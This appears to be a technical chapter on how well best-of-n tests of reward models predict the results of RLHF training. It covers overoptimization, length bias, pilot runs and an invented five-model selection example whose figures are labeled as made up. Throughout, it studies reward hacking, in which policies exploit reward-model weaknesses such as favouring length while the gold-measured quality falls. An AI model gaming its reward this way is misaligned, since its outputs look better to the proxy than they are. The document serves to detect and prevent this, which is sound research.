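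An adaptive reward model is especially hard to judge with a best-of-n test, because the test measures it before it has adapted. On held-out preference pairs, the original reward model had an accuracy of 72.3%. Adding the untrained network lowered this to 68.3% with the Qwen policy and 69.2% with the Llama policy. After training with RLOO, accuracy rose to 77.4% with Qwen and 78.6% with Llama. A best-of-n test before training would probably have favored the original reward model, but Huang and colleagues got better policies from the one that adapted.

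## How can a best-of-n test be made to say more about training?

A developer running a best-of-n test chooses the language model that writes the answers, the range of n, the prompts and the measure of quality, and each choice affects how closely the test resembles training. The developer can also take other measurements from the stored answers with almost no extra work, and can use a short training run to learn some things that sampling can't show.

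### Which model should write the answers?

Malik and colleagues used Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak model, after also trying the finished Tulu 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. The stronger models got too many answers right for the test to distinguish reward models well. If a model answers each question correctly half the time, a random choice among its 16 answers scores 50% and a perfect reward model scores almost 100%. If the model is right 95% of the time, the gap is only 5 points. The gap shrinks tenfold, while the random error in a test on 1,000 prompts falls only from about 1.6 points to 0.7.

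With the stronger models, results on one task also stopped correlating with results on the others. This would happen if random error was much larger than the differences between reward models.

A weak generator helps the test separate reward models more clearly, but the result may not apply to the policy a developer plans to train. Malik and colleagues avoided this problem because their PPO runs started from the same weak model, but a developer who uses their best-of-16 scores to choose a reward model for a much stronger policy still faces it. A reward model can do well on a weak model's answers by catching plain arithmetic mistakes. A strong policy seldom makes such mistakes, so its training depends more on whether the reward model can tell good answers from slightly better ones.

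For the best-of-n test in *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) used Tulu 2 13B to write answers to programming and math problems. Reward models with higher scores on their benchmark brought larger gains. Their PPO policies also came from Tulu 2 13B, but that model dates from 2023, and few developers would start training from it now. They measured each gain against greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most likely next token. The average sampled answer is a better baseline for a forecast, because training also starts from sampled answers.

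A developer can instead keep the policy they intend to train and choose prompts that are neither trivial nor impossible for it. Frick and colleagues sampled 32 answers per prompt and, with a few exceptions, dropped prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% were correct. This helps the test distinguish between reward models even when the policy is strong, but it requires more prompts at the start.

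The dropped prompts are still worth scoring. When all 32 answers to a prompt are correct, best-of-n accuracy is 100% whichever answer the reward model picks. But if the reward model consistently scores the longest answer highest, training on that prompt will push the policy toward longer answers.

### Why one value of n is not enough

Testing a single value of n gives only one point on a curve, and the curve may start to fall just beyond it. The next table uses the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n results, with made-up constants for two reward models.

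| Gain in gold reward | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1, β = 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 1.15 | 1.25 |
| α = 1.4, β = 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.45 |

The two would score the same in a best-of-16 test, and the second would score higher in a best-of-4 test. The second peaks at an n of about 18, while the first is still improving at 1,000.

In real data, answer quality can also start to fall at values of n that are practical to test. In Frick and colleagues' programming data, many reward models were already being overoptimized by n = 32. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stored 512 answers to each of 1,319 grade-school math problems from three small language models. With an older 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, the average score of the chosen answers kept rising with n, while their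 accuracy peaked and then fell.

A developer can look for a turning point by plotting the average gold reward of the chosen answers against their average proxy score at n = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The proxy axis should be in standard deviations of the starting policy's scores, because reward models use different scales. The developer can later add points from a training run to the same plot. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, human labelers rated best-of-n and PPO policies with the same average reward as similar in quality, although PPO had moved further from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that PPO lagged somewhat at first, so a small shortfall in gold reward is normal. A large shortfall suggests that training has led to answers that the proxy scores too highly.

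One stored set of answers is enough for the whole curve, but a set of short answers often contains duplicates. Schweisthal and colleagues use a formula that allows for them. If M is the number of stored answers to a prompt, E the number that score no higher than a given answer and L the number that score lower, the chance that best-of-n picks this answer is

$$\frac{\binom{E}{n}-\binom{L}{n}}{\binom{M}{n}}$$

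If two of four stored answers are the same and score highest, five of the six possible pairs contain at least one of them, so the chance of getting that answer at n = 2 is 5/6.

The estimates become less precise as n approaches M, the number of stored answers per prompt. The top answer's chance of being picked is n/M, so with 512 stored answers, a single answer has half the weight in each prompt's best-of-256 result.

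If human grades are expensive, researchers can grade only one randomly chosen answer per prompt. Schweisthal and colleagues predict the grades of the other answers and use the real grades to correct the predictions, giving more weight to answers that best-of-n would be likely to pick. In a simulation, their 95% confidence intervals were about nine times as wide at n = 256 as at n = 8, because best-of-256 would pick few of the graded answers.

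A curve that doesn't turn is weak evidence of safety, as the conservative ensembles that Coste and colleagues tested showed under PPO.

### The gold measure has to be independent

If the gold measure shares the reward model's errors, the gold curve will keep rising even as the answers get worse. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Its gold judge, fine-tuned from Qwen3, preferred policies trained with one type of reward model in seven of eight comparisons. When a different Qwen model compared 80 pairs of answers from two of those settings, it chose the same side 42 times, barely more than half.

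The gold measure is also more likely to be wrong about the answers best-of-n chooses, because they are unusual. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of image generators, used an automatic measure that had come to agree less with human judgment as models improved, so its researchers checked by hand both random images and the images best-of-n had picked. The same check makes sense for text, and reading 50 chosen answers at the largest n takes an hour or two.

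### Which prompts, and how to sample

In training, the reward model scores answers to the training prompts, so the best-of-n prompts should come from the same source, but they commonly don't. *From Correctness to Utility* (2026) ran best-of-n with four language models and n from 1 to 128 on problems from three math tests, but its reinforcement learning used a separate set, DAPO-Math-17K. Malik and colleagues also used different prompts for best-of-16 and PPO.

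The test can use held-out prompts instead of the training prompts. Razin and colleagues measured the accuracy and reward variance of their reward models on the training prompts and on held-out prompts from the same dataset, and got nearly identical values. A developer can therefore set aside a thousand prompts before training the reward model. This also avoids testing the reward model on pairs it has already seen, which would make it look better than it is.

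No study has varied only the test prompts to see whether the forecast improves. The best indirect evidence comes from Ivison and colleagues, who saw a large difference when they changed only the training prompts.

A best-of-n test should also use the temperature and top-p planned for training, or it will leave out the unusual answers that matter most for overoptimization. *From Correctness to Utility* sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8, so the model could choose each token only from the likeliest ones that together make up at least 80% of the probability. If one token has a 90% chance and another has 10%, these settings remove the second one, while a training run without them would choose it one time in ten.

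### What else the same answers can show

Some evidence supports measuring the spread of a reward model's scores within each prompt, because this spread correlated with early gains in gold reward in the main experiment by Razin and colleagues. To measure it, a developer divides all of the reward model's scores by their overall standard deviation, computes the variance of the scores for each prompt, and averages the variances. Accuracy on the policy's own answers correlated at −0.28 with the same gains, largely because the experiment included the artificial reward model with perfect accuracy and very low variance. Spread should matter less under GRPO.

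There is also support for measuring how accurately the reward model ranks the policy's own answers, but in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* this accuracy predicted PPO results no better than best-of-5 did. It does use the data more fully, because 16 answers form 120 pairs. PPO results depended more on how well the reward model ranked the best answers, so it is reasonable to compute accuracy separately for pairs of good answers. Nobody has shown that this improves the forecast.

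A reward model's average score can hide a weakness on some kinds of prompt. Frick and colleagues trained nine policies with DPO, each using a different reward model, and collected 12,190 human votes comparing the policies. Accuracy on human preferences predicted the votes best when it was measured on each reward model's weakest categories of prompt, with a correlation of up to 0.80. The researchers suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any domain. The highest and final points on the best-of-n curve predicted the votes less well than accuracy did, but Frick and colleagues think these measures could be more useful for algorithms with a higher risk of overoptimization.

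The correlation between score and length is a sensible warning sign, though the evidence for it is indirect. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a reward model gave a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat a score of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered the score by only 0.01. Adding a few words to the wrong version then raised its score by 0.19. Best-of-n would choose correctly between the two short versions, but in training, the reward for length would be far larger than the penalty for the error.

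The same study also examined PPO policies trained with four reward models. The better a reward model was at preferring a short correct answer to a long wrong one, the less the trained policy's win rate depended on length. This supports testing for length bias, although four reward models are few and the test used specially written pairs instead of the policy's own samples.

Length sometimes reflects quality, so a correlation between the reward model's score and length doesn't by itself show that the model overvalues length. A developer can compute the correlation within each prompt for both the reward model and the gold measure. If it is 0.5 for the reward model and 0.1 for the gold measure, the reward model probably overvalues length.

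### Does a short training run predict a long one?

A pilot run is the start of a training run, used to decide whether to continue it. It covers what best-of-n leaves out, including the change in the policy, the effect of score gaps and any problem with the value model. But a reward model that beats another in the pilot may fall behind it later in training.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* has some of the most detailed curves on this point. It trained policies to write stories with online DPO, in which the current policy writes two answers, a judge picks one, and the update favors that answer. Like PPO, online DPO samples fresh answers from the policy as it changes, but it is a different algorithm. The paper converted the gold judge's verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a 100-point lead usually means winning about 64% of the time.

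One 4-billion-parameter policy, trained with a judge fine-tuned for the task, reached a rating of 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. Another, trained with the original version of the judge, peaked lower but was rated 542 at step 460. The fine-tuned judge was therefore the better choice if the developer kept the best checkpoint, but not if they kept the last one.

The decline also began at very different times. With the same type of judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320, while two smaller policies were still near their peaks when training ended. A 100-step pilot would have missed these declines.

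Piloting on a smaller policy to save money also looks risky. With a 0.6-billion-parameter policy, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict produced slightly higher peaks than judges that answered directly. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, the direct judge led by about 300 points. None of these figures is averaged over repeated runs, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

Short pilots also favor reward models that improve the policy quickly. A short pilot would have underrated the largest reward models that Coste and colleagues tested. It would also have overrated some of the reward models that Razin and colleagues trained, which produced early gains that later leveled off.

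A pilot is therefore better for finding failures than for picking a winner. If the gold reward falls early while the proxy reward rises, as happened with two of the baselines Fang and colleagues tested, there is little reason to continue without changing something. Reading the answers also helps, because some failures don't show up in the ratings. In one setting of the story-writing study, 94% of the stories from a highly rated checkpoint opened with the same line.

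A pilot covering the first quarter of a full 768-GPU-hour PPO run would take about 192 GPU-hours. It should follow the full run's learning-rate schedule so that the developer can continue it instead of starting again.

### Choosing among five reward models

Suppose a developer has an 8-billion-parameter policy, five reward models of the same size and 2,000 GPU-hours. Training a policy with each would take 3,840 GPU-hours. The developer sets aside 1,000 training prompts, samples 128 answers to each from the starting policy, and scores them all with every reward model, which takes about 12 GPU-hours at the speed Malik and colleagues report. The results below are invented. Gains are in percentage points over the average sampled answer, with a random error of about one point. The gold measure's correlation with length is 0.12.

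| Reward model | Started from | Gain, n = 16 | Gain, n = 64 | Spread within prompts | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | The policy's checkpoint | +6.0 | +6.9 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| W | The policy's checkpoint | +5.6 | +6.6 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| X | A different branch | +7.1 | +8.2 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Y | The policy's checkpoint | +5.8 | +3.0 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Z | The policy's checkpoint | +0.3 | −0.9 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

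1. **Reject Z.** It shows no clear gain at any n. Schweisthal and colleagues use a similar rule for deployment, going back to a single sample unless the lower confidence bound on the improvement is above zero. In RewardBench 2, the two reward models with the lowest best-of-16 scores also trained the two worst policies.
2. **Reject Y in its present form.** Its gains shrink between n = 16 and n = 64, and its scores follow length far more closely than quality does. The starting policy already writes the answers that fool it, so training would find them early. Retraining Y on data with less length bias might make it usable.
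3. **Keep V, W and X, and ignore their order.** They are only 1.5 points apart at n = 16, and among the good matched models in RewardBench 2, best-of-16 ranked pairs no better than chance. W's narrow spread may slow training under PPO, but that alone is no reason to drop it.
4. **Retrain X from the policy's own checkpoint.** X resembles the Llama-based reward models that did best in best-of-16 and then trained weak policies. One pass through the same preference data takes about 64 GPU-hours, and testing the new version, X2, takes between two and three more.
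5. **Run pilots with V, W, X and X2.** Four quarter-length runs cost 768 GPU-hours. The developer plots gold against proxy reward at each checkpoint, next to the best-of-n curves, and drops any reward model whose gold reward is falling. One that is merely slow can stay if its gold reward rises in step with its proxy reward.
6. **Finish two runs.** Continuing two of the pilots to full length costs another 1,152 GPU-hours and brings the total to almost exactly 2,000, leaving out the cost of generating and grading answers. Finishing two runs protects against a late change of order, which repeating the pilots would not reveal.

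The developer then grades the best checkpoint of each run on fresh prompts, because the highest of many noisy scores usually overestimates the checkpoint's true quality. If the two policies differ by less than about a point, the difference is no larger than the gap Malik and colleagues saw between runs with the same recipe, and either reward model is a reasonable choice.
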